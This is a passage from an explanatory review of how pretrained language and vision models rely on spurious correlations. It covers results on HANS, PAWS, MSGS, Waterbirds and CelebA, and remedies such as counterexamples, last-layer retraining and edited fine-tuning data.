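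Results on HANS are similarly uneven. The hypotheses in its three parts respectively reuse the premise's words in any order, copy a continuous stretch of it, and copy a complete grammatical unit. About 85% of MNLI's 727 counterexamples belong to the first part. BERT-base scored 75.8% on that part, 52.7% on continuous stretches and 59.1% on grammatical units. RoBERTa-base scored higher on all three, at 88.5%, 63.9% and 70.0%, but it also did best on the part with the most MNLI counterexamples.

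They addressed this with multi-task learning, which trains one model on several datasets at once, sharing all its weights except for a separate final layer per dataset. Training on natural language inference data alongside QQP raised accuracy on PAWS from 36.1% to 45.9% for BERT-base and from 42.6% to 51.7% for RoBERTa-base, without reducing QQP accuracy. On HANS, the method helped BERT-base (62.5% to 68.2%) but not RoBERTa-base (74.1% to 72.8%).

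In this setting, Tu and colleagues also removed only the 228 QQP counterexamples whose two questions have complete word overlap, about 6 in every 10,000 pairs. BERT's accuracy on PAWS fell from 45.9% to 38.2%, most of the way back to its score without the extra datasets. Removing 228 random pairs lowered accuracy by 1.6 points. Removing the 727 counterexamples from MNLI, now an auxiliary dataset, had little more effect than removing random MNLI pairs. The extra data helped the model learn from QQP's own counterexamples but could not replace them.

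A developer can also use the counterexamples without knowing which feature is spurious. Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples*, trained a weak classifier that ignores word order and recorded the examples it never learned, or learned and later got wrong. Among these 63,390 MNLI pairs, high word overlap was no longer associated with entailment. They fine-tuned BERT on all of MNLI and then again on only these pairs. Accuracy on HANS rose from 62.9% to 70.5%, whereas a second round on the same number of random pairs gave 63.6%. On PAWS, the method raised BERT's accuracy from 34.5% to 48.8%. It reduced held-out accuracy by 1.3 points on MNLI and 1.9 on QQP, so some of the gain may come from trading held-out accuracy for robustness, not from choosing a better model among equally accurate ones.

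As in the sample-size results of Declèves and colleagues, pretraining reduces the number of examples a model needs, but some counterexamples must be present. Tu and colleagues described this as a failure to extrapolate, and left open why pretrained models generalize from a few hundred counterexamples instead of memorizing them. Their deletion experiment also hints at what happens when no counterexamples remain, since the models followed word overlap even though the intended rule still fit every remaining pair.

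### Training data that fit two rules perfectly

Natural datasets are poorly suited to testing whether pretrained models always fall back on the cruder rule, because it is hard to find and remove every counterexample. Researchers therefore build training sets in which two rules agree on every example, then test the model on examples where the rules disagree. Linguists call this a poverty-of-the-stimulus design, after the argument that children hear too little speech to infer the grammar they end up with.

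*Learning Which Features Matter* (Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced 20 such tasks, called MSGS (Mixed Signals Generalization Set). Each task pairs one of four linguistic features, such as whether the main verb ends in "-ing", with one of five surface features, such as whether the sentence contains the word "the". In the training data, every sentence labelled 1 has both features and every sentence labelled 0 has neither. The test sentences come from different templates and have only one of the two features. The researchers summarized a model's behaviour as the correlation between its predictions and the linguistic rule, which is 1 if the model always follows the linguistic rule and −1 if it always follows the surface rule.

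To vary the amount of pretraining, they trained 12 RoBERTa models, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words, and added the public RoBERTa-base, which was pretrained on an estimated 30 billion. They first checked whether each model could learn each feature when it was the only one available. Nearly all could, but models pretrained on fewer than 100 million words struggled with two of the linguistic features, so the researchers discarded the affected results.

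Despite this ability, every model trained on up to 1 billion words mostly followed the surface rule. Only RoBERTa-base fairly regularly preferred the linguistic rule, and it still followed the surface rule much of the time. The preference depended on which linguistic and surface rules were paired. RoBERTa-base usually ignored a perfect correlation between the label and the word "the", but models generally used capitalization readily, and few used sentence length at all.

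Warstadt and colleagues then replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training examples with counterexamples to the surface rule. The models pretrained on 1 billion words switched to the linguistic rule between 0.1% and 0.3%, and those pretrained on 10 or 100 million words switched between 0.3% and 1%. The models pretrained on 1 million words never fully switched. In the task that pairs irregular past-tense verbs with title case, RoBERTa-base needed 10 counterexamples in 10,000 to switch, while the models pretrained on 100 million and 1 billion words needed 100.

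More pretraining thus made models more likely to adopt the intended rule and less dependent on counterexamples, even long after they had become able to represent the features. The evidence is weakest for the last and largest step, from 1 billion to 30 billion words. It comes from a single checkpoint, which other researchers had pretrained on a broader mixture of text and which was also of the largest model size that Warstadt and colleagues considered. The checkpoint's results were mixed and leave most of the 20 tasks without a settled answer.

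*Coloring the Blank Slate* (Mueller, Frank and colleagues, 2022) reports a stronger preference in models trained to rewrite sentences, for example to turn a statement into a yes-or-no question. English speakers do this by moving the auxiliary verb of the main clause to the front. A simpler rule moves whichever auxiliary comes first. The two rules gave the same result on the training sentences, but they give different results when a relative clause follows the subject, as in "My unicorn that hasn't amused the yaks has eaten." The grammatical question starts with "Has", and the simpler rule produces "Hasn't my unicorn that amused the yaks has eaten?"

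The researchers fine-tuned T5 and BART, two pretrained models that convert one text into another, and their multilingual versions, mT5 and mBART, and compared them with small networks trained from scratch. All the models rewrote at least 93% of held-out sentences correctly. On English sentences where the rules disagree, two networks trained from scratch picked the right auxiliary in 7% and 11% of cases, compared with 87% for T5, 96% for BART and 99% for mT5. The pretrained models also did much better at turning active sentences into passive ones, scoring between 80% and 100%, while the networks trained from scratch scored 4% and 5%. German versions of both tasks showed the same pattern, although one network trained from scratch reached 33% and 44%, perhaps because German articles mark the role of each noun.

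mBART on English questions was the exception among the pretrained models. It averaged 59% during fine-tuning but peaked above 90%, while its held-out accuracy was 100%. Within one run, the model followed different rules at different points with the same held-out score, so pretraining had not determined which rule it would learn.

T5 and its relatives are much larger than the networks trained from scratch, and size might have explained the difference. To test this, Mueller and colleagues randomized the weights of the pretrained models and trained them again for up to 500 passes. The retrained models' best accuracy on the disputed word was between 25% and 50%, and they almost never got a whole sentence right. They did not follow the simpler rule consistently either. The preference for grammatical structure came from pretraining.

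A model could have memorized the transformation during pretraining if the corpus held statements next to the corresponding questions. To check, the researchers searched 118.3 million English sentences from mT5's pretraining corpus. They found 13 adjacent pairs of statement and question with two auxiliaries, and the simpler rule accounted for all 13. From the frequency of such pairs and of relative clauses after subjects, they estimated that mT5 saw about two pairs in all its pretraining that could have distinguished the rules. The estimate assumes that the two frequencies are independent.

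The corpus did contain many well-formed questions. A model might start with "Has" only because the alternative leads to a sentence unlike any it has read. Mueller and colleagues think this unlikely, because their models choose the first word before generating the rest and readily produced other kinds of ungrammatical output, such as repeating the auxiliary in its old place. Either way, the knowledge came from pretraining text that never demonstrated the task. The overview *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) cites this sort of finding to argue that pretrained networks can have quite different inductive biases from the same networks trained from scratch.

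### How easily the model can extract each feature

RoBERTa-base could rely on verb forms and ignore "the", yet on MNLI the same model relied on word overlap once the counterexamples were removed. Both results would follow if a model adopts whichever feature pretraining has made easier to extract. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) turns that idea into a measurable hypothesis. It starts from an apparent contradiction about BERT. Probing classifiers, small models trained to read information out of a network's internal representations, can recover who did what to whom from BERT's representations with over 90% accuracy, yet BERT fine-tuned on MNLI acts as if it had no such information.

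Their answer is that recoverability in itself matters less than relative ease. They measure ease by minimum description length (MDL). Imagine sending someone the labels for a list of sentences that they already have. The first block of $n_1$ yes-or-no labels costs one bit each. Then a classifier trains on the labels already sent and predicts the next block, so that only its errors and its uncertainty cost bits:

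$$\mathrm{MDL} = n_1 - \sum_{i} \log_2 p_i(\text{labels of block } i+1 \mid \text{sentences of block } i+1)$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the classifier assigns after training on the first $i$ blocks. A feature that the model picks up from a few examples has a low MDL. One that takes many examples has a high MDL, even if the model finally detects it perfectly. The ratio $\mathrm{MDL}(s)/\mathrm{MDL}(t)$, for a spurious feature $s$ and an intended feature $t$, is greater than 1 when the intended feature is the easier one.

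One test used a small network without pretraining and artificial lists of ten numbers. The spurious feature was the presence of the number 2. When the intended feature was the presence of the number 1, the ratio was slightly above 1, and the network learned to rely on the intended feature with counterexamples in only 0.1% of the data. When the intended feature was that the first and last numbers match, the ratio was about 0.001, and the network kept relying on the number 2 even with many counterexamples.

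Lovering and colleagues made 20 datasets in which the model must separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. In one of them, the intended feature is that the verb agrees with its subject, and the spurious feature is that the noun just before the verb is singular. They fine-tuned several pretrained models on 2,000 sentences with counterexample rates from 0% to 50%, and recorded the lowest rate at which each model performed almost perfectly. This rate was lower when the intended feature was easier relative to the spurious one. The rank correlation between relative ease and the lowest rate was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the intended feature was much easier than the spurious one, the models ignored the spurious feature even with no counterexamples in the data.

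This account covers both kinds of experiment. Without counterexamples, the model uses the rule that pretraining has made easier to extract, whether or not the developer wanted it. Counterexamples make the model more likely to use the intended feature, and the number needed grows with the difficulty of that feature. The HANS and PAWS results fit this account, since models learned the HANS distinction at once and the PAWS distinction slowly. So do the results from MNLI with the high-overlap pairs deleted. Word overlap is easy to detect, whereas entailment depends on syntax, word meaning and world knowledge together, and Warstadt and colleagues suggest that a preference for such a feature should take more pretraining than a preference for verb endings. By Tu and colleagues' count, counterexamples make up about 0.19% of MNLI. That is a larger share than RoBERTa-base needed for some MSGS tasks,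 but it did not bring the model above 74.1% on HANS.

The fit is less impressive than it looks, however, because only Lovering and colleagues measured extractability. The other studies showed which rule the models adopted, and one can always call that rule the easier one afterwards. In the control tasks of Warstadt and colleagues, models scored near perfect on both kinds of feature, so the tasks don't show which kind is easier. Even the MDL measure is close to what it is used to predict. It records how fast the model learns a feature in isolation, with all its weights free to change, and the prediction is that the model will rely on the faster-learned feature when it could use either. The prediction could still have failed, since a model could have learned both features and weighted them by their reliability. But a correlation of −0.50 leaves a good deal unexplained, and Lovering and colleagues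 say that they have not shown extractability to be the cause. Showing that would require making a feature easier or harder to extract before fine-tuning, for instance with an intermediate task, and checking whether this changes which feature the model relies on.

Studies of other training methods found similar results. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), small networks first learned both an easy and a hard feature. Classifiers on top of their representations then had to predict a label related to both features. When both were highly predictive, the classifiers relied strongly on the easier one. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) reports the same bias when models are fine-tuned with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to a reward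 for its outputs.

Pretraining can also make the intended feature harder to extract. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) found that when several features are equally predictive, a network may enhance one of them, usually the one that was easiest to decode before training, and suppress the others. If a pretraining task never requires a certain feature, the model may start at a disadvantage on a later task that does.

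### Ambiguous examples in a prompt

In all of these experiments, the designer chose the intended rule. The training data do not support that choice, and another user with the same data could want the other rule. Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) addressed this problem in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*. They studied which rule a model follows when given a few examples and how easily a user can steer it to the other.

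In January 2023, Si and colleagues tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 on prompts containing 16 examples that two rules explained equally well. For instance, the examples labelled 1 might be positive film reviews and those labelled 0 negative restaurant reviews. The label could then depend on sentiment or topic, and the model's label for a positive restaurant review shows which rule it has adopted. The first version, davinci, had only been pretrained. The second, text-davinci-002, had different pretraining data and had also been instruction-tuned, meaning it was trained further on instructions paired with good responses.

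Both models relied on sentiment much more than on topic, length, punctuation or particular words. On potentially toxic comments, neither clearly favored one feature. On MNLI and a question-answering dataset, davinci tended to follow shallow features such as word overlap, while text-davinci-002 followed the meaning the dataset's creators intended. Si and colleagues suggest that text-davinci-002's instruction tuning may have included similar tasks. Because the task data were identical, the difference came from the models' earlier training. This is a clear case of relocation, though the experiment does not show whether the pretraining data or the instruction tuning was responsible.

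The researchers then tried to steer the models by giving the labels meaningful names instead of 0 and 1, adding an instruction, adding an explanation after each example, or including examples that contradict the unwanted rule. The table shows how often, in percent, the models followed the rule the user wanted, averaged over datasets. The columns for the dataset's own rule leave out the sentiment data, where the models needed no steering.

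| Prompt | davinci, dataset's own rule | text-davinci-002, dataset's own rule | davinci, alternative rule | text-davinci-002, alternative rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous examples only | 39.5 | 59.1 | 46.9 | 30.5 |
| Meaningful label names | 51.4 | 66.2 | 62.5 | 54.9 |
| Instruction | 41.1 | 71.3 | 44.5 | 54.7 |
| Explanations | 53.9 | 66.0 | 61.2 | 64.3 |
| Examples that contradict the other rule | 52.4 | 68.5 | 65.5 | 51.6 |

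Steering worked best when the model had no strong initial preference. Even when the examples ruled out the dataset's own rule, text-davinci-002 followed the alternative only about half the time, and for some features, such as punctuation, it kept using sentiment despite both instructions and contrary examples. A strong preference that saves one user from specifying the task therefore makes it harder for another user to get a different one. Instructions changed the instruction-tuned model's behavior a good deal but davinci's hardly at all.

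How a model generalizes from examples may depend on whether it sees them in a prompt or in fine-tuning. Lampinen and Chaudhry (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave large pretrained models the same information either in the prompt or through fine-tuning. Overall, the models generalized more flexibly from the prompt, with some exceptions. Fine-tuned models improved when the fine-tuning data also included inferences that a model had drawn in context. A checkpoint's preferences therefore depend partly on how the developer uses it, and it can look better when tested with prompts than it would after fine-tuning.

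### Sentence patterns tied to subject matter

*Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar et al., 2025) looks for such shortcuts in models that have gone through both large-scale pretraining and instruction tuning. It examines a correlation between a question's grammar and its subject matter. The paper represents a sentence by its sequence of parts of speech, called a syntactic template. "Where is Paris located?" becomes adverb, verb, proper noun, verb. If most training questions with this template are about geography, a model can learn to answer based on the template instead of the question's meaning. It may then still answer "France" when asked "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same template but no meaning.

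They created the correlation deliberately by taking facts from a database derived from Wikipedia, such as a city's country or a film's genre, and writing each type of fact in its own sentence pattern. They fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo-2, an open family of models pretrained on about three trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), on 21,606 of these examples. They then tested the models on each type of fact, using both its own pattern and a pattern from another type. The table gives the accuracy of the instruction-tuned versions in percent, with the fact type's own pattern before the slash and the other type's pattern after it.

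| Wording of the test prompt | 1 billion weights | 7 billion weights | 13 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 93 / 42 | 92 / 51 | 94 / 40 |
| Synonyms | 91 / 40 | 91 / 43 | 93 / 42 |
| Antonyms | 90 / 41 | 90 / 49 | 93 / 56 |
| Random words in the same pattern | 24 / 25 | 22 / 27 | 13 / 24 |
| Paraphrase in a different pattern | 53 / 44 | 75 / 63 | 84 / 50 |

With the wording the models had trained on, a borrowed syntactic pattern lowered their accuracy by 41 to 54 points, and neither a larger model nor instruction tuning removed the effect. Replacing words with their antonyms made almost no difference as long as the pattern stayed the same, which Shaib and colleagues take as a sign that syntax can override meaning. However, random words in the same pattern lowered accuracy to between 13% and 24%, so the models must have used more than the sequence of parts of speech, perhaps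 a resemblance to the training sentences.

The design also limits what the drop can show. Shaib and colleagues worded every sentence neutrally, stating only that the subject is associated with the answer, not how. A model therefore has to infer whether a question concerns a country or a genre, using either the subject or the sentence pattern, which was a perfect guide in training. Treating the pattern as part of the question is then a reasonable inference from the training data. The experiment demonstrates that pretraining on trillions of tokens doesn't stop a model from adopting a new correlation in fine-tuning, but it is weaker evidence about what happens when a shortcut conflicts with a clearly stated meaning. The researchers also didn't measure how easily the models could extract either feature, so the result cannot confirm the account of Lovering and colleagues.

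Their second experiment tested models as released by their developers, using prompts from FlanV2, a collection of instruction-tuning data that fills a fixed set of templates for each task. For sentiment classification of short messages, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 scored 85% on reworded versions of the templates that counted as familiar and 48% on the others. GPT-4o fell from 69% to 36%, and Llama-4-Maverick scored 33% on both. On a natural language inference task with explanations, scores dropped by 15 points for OLMo-2, 23 for GPT-4o and 3 for Llama-4-Maverick.

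These gaps should be read cautiously, because Shaib and colleagues could not check which templates had appeared with which examples in a model's training data. They instead counted a template as familiar for an example if the model answered correctly with it, and as unfamiliar if the model answered wrongly. Synonyms change a prompt only slightly, so any model whose answers vary with phrasing would score better on familiar templates than on unfamiliar ones, whether or not it had learned to link syntax with subject. Of the models they tested, only OLMo-2 is known to have been trained on the two datasets, and they call their findings on GPT-4o and Llama-4 speculative. They also did not test reasoning models, which generate intermediate steps before answering.

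## Vision models on unfamiliar inputs and biased training sets

Pretraining raised language models' scores on HANS and MNLI together, so it is hard to tell whether the models learned a better rule or only became more accurate overall. Vision researchers have a measure that distinguishes between these explanations.

### Effective robustness

ImageNet is a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, and ImageNet-V2 is a newer test set meant to reproduce the original one. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) compared 204 classifiers on these and other test sets. The 78 trained on ImageNet in the ordinary way all scored lower on ImageNet-V2. Their accuracy on the original test set almost perfectly predicted their accuracy on the new one, whatever their architecture.

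A model's effective robustness is the amount by which it exceeds this prediction. Cohen-Wang and colleagues take models trained from scratch as the baseline and fit a line to their accuracies on the probit scale. The probit of an accuracy $p$, written $\Phi^{-1}(p)$, is the point on a standard normal curve with a share $p$ of the area to its left, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. The scale stretches the range near 100%, where models have little room to differ, and this brings the relationship closer to a straight line. With a fitted slope $a$ and intercept $b$, the effective robustness of a model $M$ is

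$$\mathrm{ER}(M) = \mathrm{Acc}_{shifted}(M) - \Phi\left(a\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{Acc}_{held\text{-}out}(M)) + b\right)$$

Suppose the models trained from scratch give $a = 1$ and $b = -0.4$, and a researcher tests two pretrained models.

| Pretrained model | Held-out accuracy | Predicted shifted accuracy | Actual shifted accuracy | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 67.1% | 75.0% | 7.9 points |
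| B | 90% | 81.1% | 81.5% | 0.4 points |

Model B is more accurate than model A on the shifted data, but a model trained from scratch with the same held-out accuracy as B would do about as well. Pretraining affected robustness only for model A.

Positive effective robustness is directly relevant to underspecification because it means that two pipelines with the same held-out accuracy produce predictors that behave differently on other data. Zero effective robustness is harder to interpret, because two models that both have it may still fail on different images, and a better predictor may exist that neither pipeline found.

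Of the many techniques that Taori and colleagues examined, only training on larger and more diverse data improved effective robustness on several natural shifts, and the gains were small. On newly collected test sets, the most accurate of the models that stood out gained 1.1 to 2.1 points from far more training data, while one model trained on 300 million images scored 0.23 points below what its accuracy on the original test set predicted.

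### New photographs, sketches and tints

Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared 78 models trained from scratch on ImageNet with 55 pretrained on other data and then fine-tuned on ImageNet. The largest pretrained model had a billion weights and was pretrained on two billion image-caption pairs. On ImageNet-V2, no pretrained model had an effective robustness above 1.80 points. On ImageNet Sketch, which contains drawings of the same classes, some of these models had much higher effective robustness.

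The researchers suspected that the difference lay in the type of shift, and built four artificial versions of ImageNet to test this.

| Shift | Training images | Shifted images | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious tint | half have a tint specific to their class, half a random tint | all have a random tint | in-support |
| Label shift | 500 classes supply 20% of the images and the other 500 supply 80% | the proportions are reversed | in-support |
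| Unseen tint | no added tint | all have a random tint | out-of-support |
| Flip | upright | upside down | out-of-support |

For each shift, they trained a vision transformer from scratch and drew the baseline through its accuracy at successive stages of training, since training many separate models would have taken too much computation. They then fine-tuned two pretrained models of the same size: CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with captions, and AugReg, which was trained on labelled images. Both had substantial effective robustness on the unseen tint and the flip, but close to none on the spurious tint and the label shift. Training a new final layer before the rest of the network, or starting CLIP from a classifier built from the class names, didn't change these results.

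From these results they draw a rule of thumb: pretraining can help with extrapolation but does not correct biases in the training data.

The in-support half of the rule is less informative about underspecification than it appears. An image with a class's tint probably belongs to that class, and no classifier is perfect on the picture alone, so a predictor that uses the tint should have higher held-out accuracy than one that ignores it. Class frequencies help in the same way when a picture is unclear. Relying on such cues is a structural failure, and the experiments show that pretraining doesn't repair it. The experiments don't test a task in which the intended predictor scores as well as the spurious one.

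When the researchers varied the strength of the biases, effective robustness stayed near zero except when 90% of the training images had the tint of their class, where the pretrained models did better than the line predicts. Fine-tuning CLIP with a very low learning rate, or for very few passes, gave considerable effective robustness even on the spurious tint, because the model stayed close to its robust starting point. But these settings generally lowered accuracy on both the original and the shifted data, so a developer who selects settings by held-out accuracy would reject them.

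### Dividing natural shifts by support

Natural test sets mix familiar and unfamiliar inputs, so Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained a classifier to tell ImageNet pictures from those in a shifted test set. They counted a picture as out-of-support if they estimated from the classifier's output that it was less than a fifth as likely under ImageNet as under the shifted set. They applied this method to ImageNet-V2, ImageNet Sketch and ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, cartoons and other renditions.

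On the sketches and renditions, pretrained models had much higher effective robustness on the out-of-support images than on the rest. Part of the gap arose because the out-of-support images were harder, which left more room for improvement. Reweighting the images to equalize difficulty narrowed the gap, but it remained large.

Only 162 of the sketches are in-support, against 50,727 out-of-support, so the comparison between the two groups relies on a small sample. ImageNet-V2 fits the rule less well, because pretraining brought almost no gain on the 8,080 of its 10,000 pictures that the method counted as out-of-support. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that these pictures look similar to ImageNet and that models fail on them because the pictures are harder. If so, the classifier may have separated the two sets by traces of how people collected the pictures, which have little to do with whether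 a model must extrapolate.

### Whether the rule conflicts with the language results

On HANS, pretraining did help with a spurious correlation, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues argue is consistent with their rule. In their reading of Tu and colleagues' experiments, the pretrained models extrapolated from the few counterexamples in MNLI, just as CLIP and AugReg may have extrapolated from the few randomly tinted images when 90% of the images had the tint of their class. They consider both shifts close to out-of-support, and expect pretraining to help only to a limited extent because the data are still biased.

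This removes the contradiction but makes the rule harder to apply, because support becomes a matter of degree and the rule doesn't specify a rate of counterexamples below which pretraining starts to help. Pretrained models benefited from randomly tinted images at a rate of 10% and from MNLI's counterexamples at about 0.2%. But pretraining helped very little on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits discussed below, where counterexamples make up about 1%.

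Pretraining is not guaranteed to help under an out-of-support shift either. In Tu and colleagues' deletion experiment, the HANS pairs that break the overlap rule became a new kind of input, yet most of the pretrained models fell to near chance on them. The starting weights can matter for such inputs without favouring the intended feature.

### Waterbirds and CelebA

Waterbirds and CelebA are the standard image datasets for testing whether models rely on spurious correlations. In Waterbirds, models classify birds as waterbirds or landbirds. Its makers pasted bird photographs onto scenes so that 95% of the training birds appear against a matching water or land background, which leaves 240 counterexamples among 4,795 images. In the CelebA task, models classify whether a person is blond, and gender is the spurious feature, since 24% of the women are blond and only 2% of the men. Researchers usually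 report worst-group accuracy on both, which is the accuracy on the combination of label and spurious feature where the model does worst.

Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, trained 78 models on each dataset, using many architectures and kinds of pretraining. The CelebA results fit the rule of thumb. The best worst-group accuracy from ordinary fine-tuning was 51%, and the model that reached it did not have the highest average accuracy.

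Waterbirds fits this pattern less well, because its shift is in-support and yet stronger pretraining (in a larger network) made a big difference. A ResNet-50 pretrained on the standard ImageNet reached a worst-group accuracy of 68.8%, while a ConvNeXt pretrained on ImageNet-22k, a larger version with about 22,000 classes, reached 88.9%. Part of the explanation is that ImageNet-22k has many of the Waterbirds species among its classes. A model that recognizes the bird almost perfectly can lower its training loss only slightly by using the background.

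More recent work adds to the doubts about Waterbirds. *A²* (2026) compared versions of DINOv2, an image model pretrained without labels, on centre crops of the images. Worst-group accuracy was 78.7% for a version with 21 million weights and 94.9% for one with 1.1 billion. With random crops, the smaller version's accuracy fell to 32.4%. The birds in Waterbirds tend to be centred, so a centre crop removes much of the misleading background.

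*Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) tested six pretrained networks on a harder version of the dataset, which has a second shortcut besides the background. After ordinary fine-tuning, worst-group accuracy rose from 54.7% to 85.4% with scale and stronger pretraining, but all six networks still used the shortcuts. A method designed to remove shortcuts brought all six to between 97.1% and 99.4%. Larger pretrained models therefore narrowed the gap on a spurious correlation considerably, more than the rule of thumb suggests, but the method that targeted the shortcuts narrowed it further.

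Zero-shot classifiers offer another check because they are not trained on the biased task data. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 CLIP-type models zero-shot. The best one reached a worst-group accuracy of 89.2% on CelebA, compared with the 51% that Izmailov and colleagues found for models fine-tuned on CelebA. The comparison is rough because the zero-shot models may have lower average accuracy, which the study does not report for CelebA. Still, it suggests that much of the reliance on gender came from fine-tuning.

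Larger models were not reliably better in that study. In 26 comparisons that varied only model size, the larger model did better on ImageNet in 25 but worse on CelebA's worst group in 16. On UrbanCars, where both the background and a nearby object are spurious features, the rank correlation between model size and worst-group accuracy was 0.05, or 0.19 with a different set of prompts. The amount of pretraining data correlated more consistently with worst-group accuracy, at 0.57 on CelebA and 0.41 on UrbanCars.

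### Retraining the last layer

A network that gives the background too much weight may still compute features that distinguish the birds. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on a version of Waterbirds with no birds on mismatched backgrounds. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4%. Replacing the backgrounds in the test pictures with plain grey raised this to 94%, almost as high as that of a model trained only on grey backgrounds (95.5%).

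Their remedy, deep feature reweighting (DFR), first trains the network in the usual way on all the task data. It then replaces the final layer with one fitted by logistic regression to a small held-out set in which every group is equally common, leaving the other layers unchanged. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs. The average weights each group by its share of the training data, so it serves as a proxy for held-out accuracy.

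| Dataset | Spurious feature | Worst group, before | Worst group, after DFR | Average, before | Average, after DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | background | 74.9 | 92.9 | 98.1 | 94.2 |
| CelebA | gender | 46.9 | 88.3 | 95.3 | 91.3 |
| MNLI | negation words | 65.9 | 74.7 | 82.8 | 82.1 |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | mentions of identity groups | 55.6 | 70.1 | 92.1 | 87.2 |

On MNLI, the more robust predictor's average accuracy is less than a point lower, so the original failure was almost entirely due to underspecification. On the other three datasets, it is about four or five points lower. Some of that drop may come from fitting the new layer to a small sample. But group DRO, a method that trains the whole network to do well on its worst group, also lowered average accuracy by 2.4 points on CelebA and 4.6 on Waterbirds. Much of what these benchmarks measure is therefore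 misspecification, which there is no reason to expect pretraining to fix.

Better pretraining can change which kind of failure occurs on a task. After DFR, the ConvNeXt of Izmailov and colleagues reached 97.2% on the worst group of Waterbirds. Its average accuracy was therefore at most 0.9 points below the 98.1% that the ordinary ResNet-50 reached by using the background. With the ConvNeXt's features, a predictor that largely ignores the background is nearly optimal. Ordinary fine-tuning of the same model reached only 88.9% on the worst group, so it did not fully use the features that pretraining had supplied.

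Most of those features came from pretraining. With a ResNet-50 that had never trained on Waterbirds, fitting only a final layer to balanced data gave a worst-group accuracy of 88.2%. A ConvNeXt pretrained on ImageNet-22k reached 94.0% without fine-tuning the features and 94.3% with it. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that Waterbirds is a poor test of how well a method learns features. On CelebA, fine-tuning helped more, raising the best result from 88.3% to 92.2%. They also found that group DRO barely outperformed ordinary training once both had a new final layer, so its main benefit comes from how it weights the features.

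DFR cannot recover a feature that the network never learned. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a small network from scratch on images of a handwritten digit above a photograph of a car or truck. When the digit predicted the label perfectly, the network learned too little about the vehicles for a new final layer to classify them well, but it learned enough when 1% of the data were counterexamples.

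Pretrained models can also be limited by their features. When an image combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, a model trained on ImageNet usually went by texture, choosing the shape in only 21.4% of cases. Fitting a new final layer on images without reliable texture raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on them gave 81.4%.

Results on medical images have been less encouraging. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) concluded in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* that DFR can improve worst-group accuracy but remains susceptible to spurious correlations. Izmailov and colleagues found that DFR often failed to improve models that detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays, where the spurious feature is the drain used to treat the condition. They took this as a sign that those models already weighted their features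 well.

### Combining pretraining with bias removal

If pretraining helps with extrapolation and DFR with bias, a developer may gain from using both. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this on WILDS-FMoW, a set of satellite images labelled by land use. The training images date from 2002 to 2012 and the test images from 2016 and 2017, and the score is accuracy in the world region where the model does worst. A pretrained CLIP model and DFR each gave some effective robustness over networks trained from scratch, and the combination gave the most. The two methods mostly corrected errors on different test images, and the combination corrected most of the errors that either one did.

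The roles of these methods are less distinct than this suggests. DFR fitted the final layer to images from later years than the training set, so it could also adapt to changes over time, as Izmailov and colleagues point out. A second experiment used small images with a spurious tint in training and black borders added at test time. Combining pretraining with random tints gave the highest accuracy on the shifted data but not the highest effective robustness.

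Bias removal can work even when the task data contain no counterexamples. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) applied a method called BAP to CLIP and Google's similar SigLIP 2, using a version of Waterbirds in which the background always matches the bird. Worst-group accuracy was above 90% at every model size and rose by only about three points from the smallest to the largest.

### Sixty-four pictures instead of all of CelebA

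Another way to remove a bias is to change the fine-tuning data. Cohen-Wang and colleagues first fine-tuned CLIP on all of CelebA and found little effective robustness compared with models trained from scratch. They then built a set of only 64 pictures of women, made up of 32 original portraits and a copy of each in which an image editor had changed the hair from blond to dark or the reverse. The editor sometimes altered eye colour or skin tone too, so they kept only the changes within the hair.

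CLIP fine-tuned on these 64 pictures had high accuracy and high effective robustness, on average over 64 random draws of the set. Models trained from scratch on the edited pictures were also robust, but far less accurate, even with many more examples. A simpler set of unedited pictures of women, half of them blond, also worked, though not quite as well.

A model trained without any men cannot learn to use gender, but its training data also doesn't determine how it should treat men. As in the linear model, that depends on the starting weights. CLIP generalized from women to men better than the models trained from scratch. The edited pictures thus removed the incentive to use gender but left the task underspecified, and in this case pretraining resolved the underspecification well.

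The researchers started CLIP as a zero-shot classifier for "blond" and "non-blond", so it could attempt the task before it saw any of the 64 pictures. Other tasks may not offer this advantage. Editing also requires a tool that can change the intended feature and nothing else. Hair colour is easy to isolate in a photograph, but the signs of a disease in a chest X-ray may not be.

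## Differences between runs that score the same

The experiment with 64 edited portraits used one pretrained CLIP. A second copy, pretrained on the same data from another seed, might have generalized less well from women to men. Testing a single checkpoint can't show whether it would have, so the spread between runs matters as much as the average.

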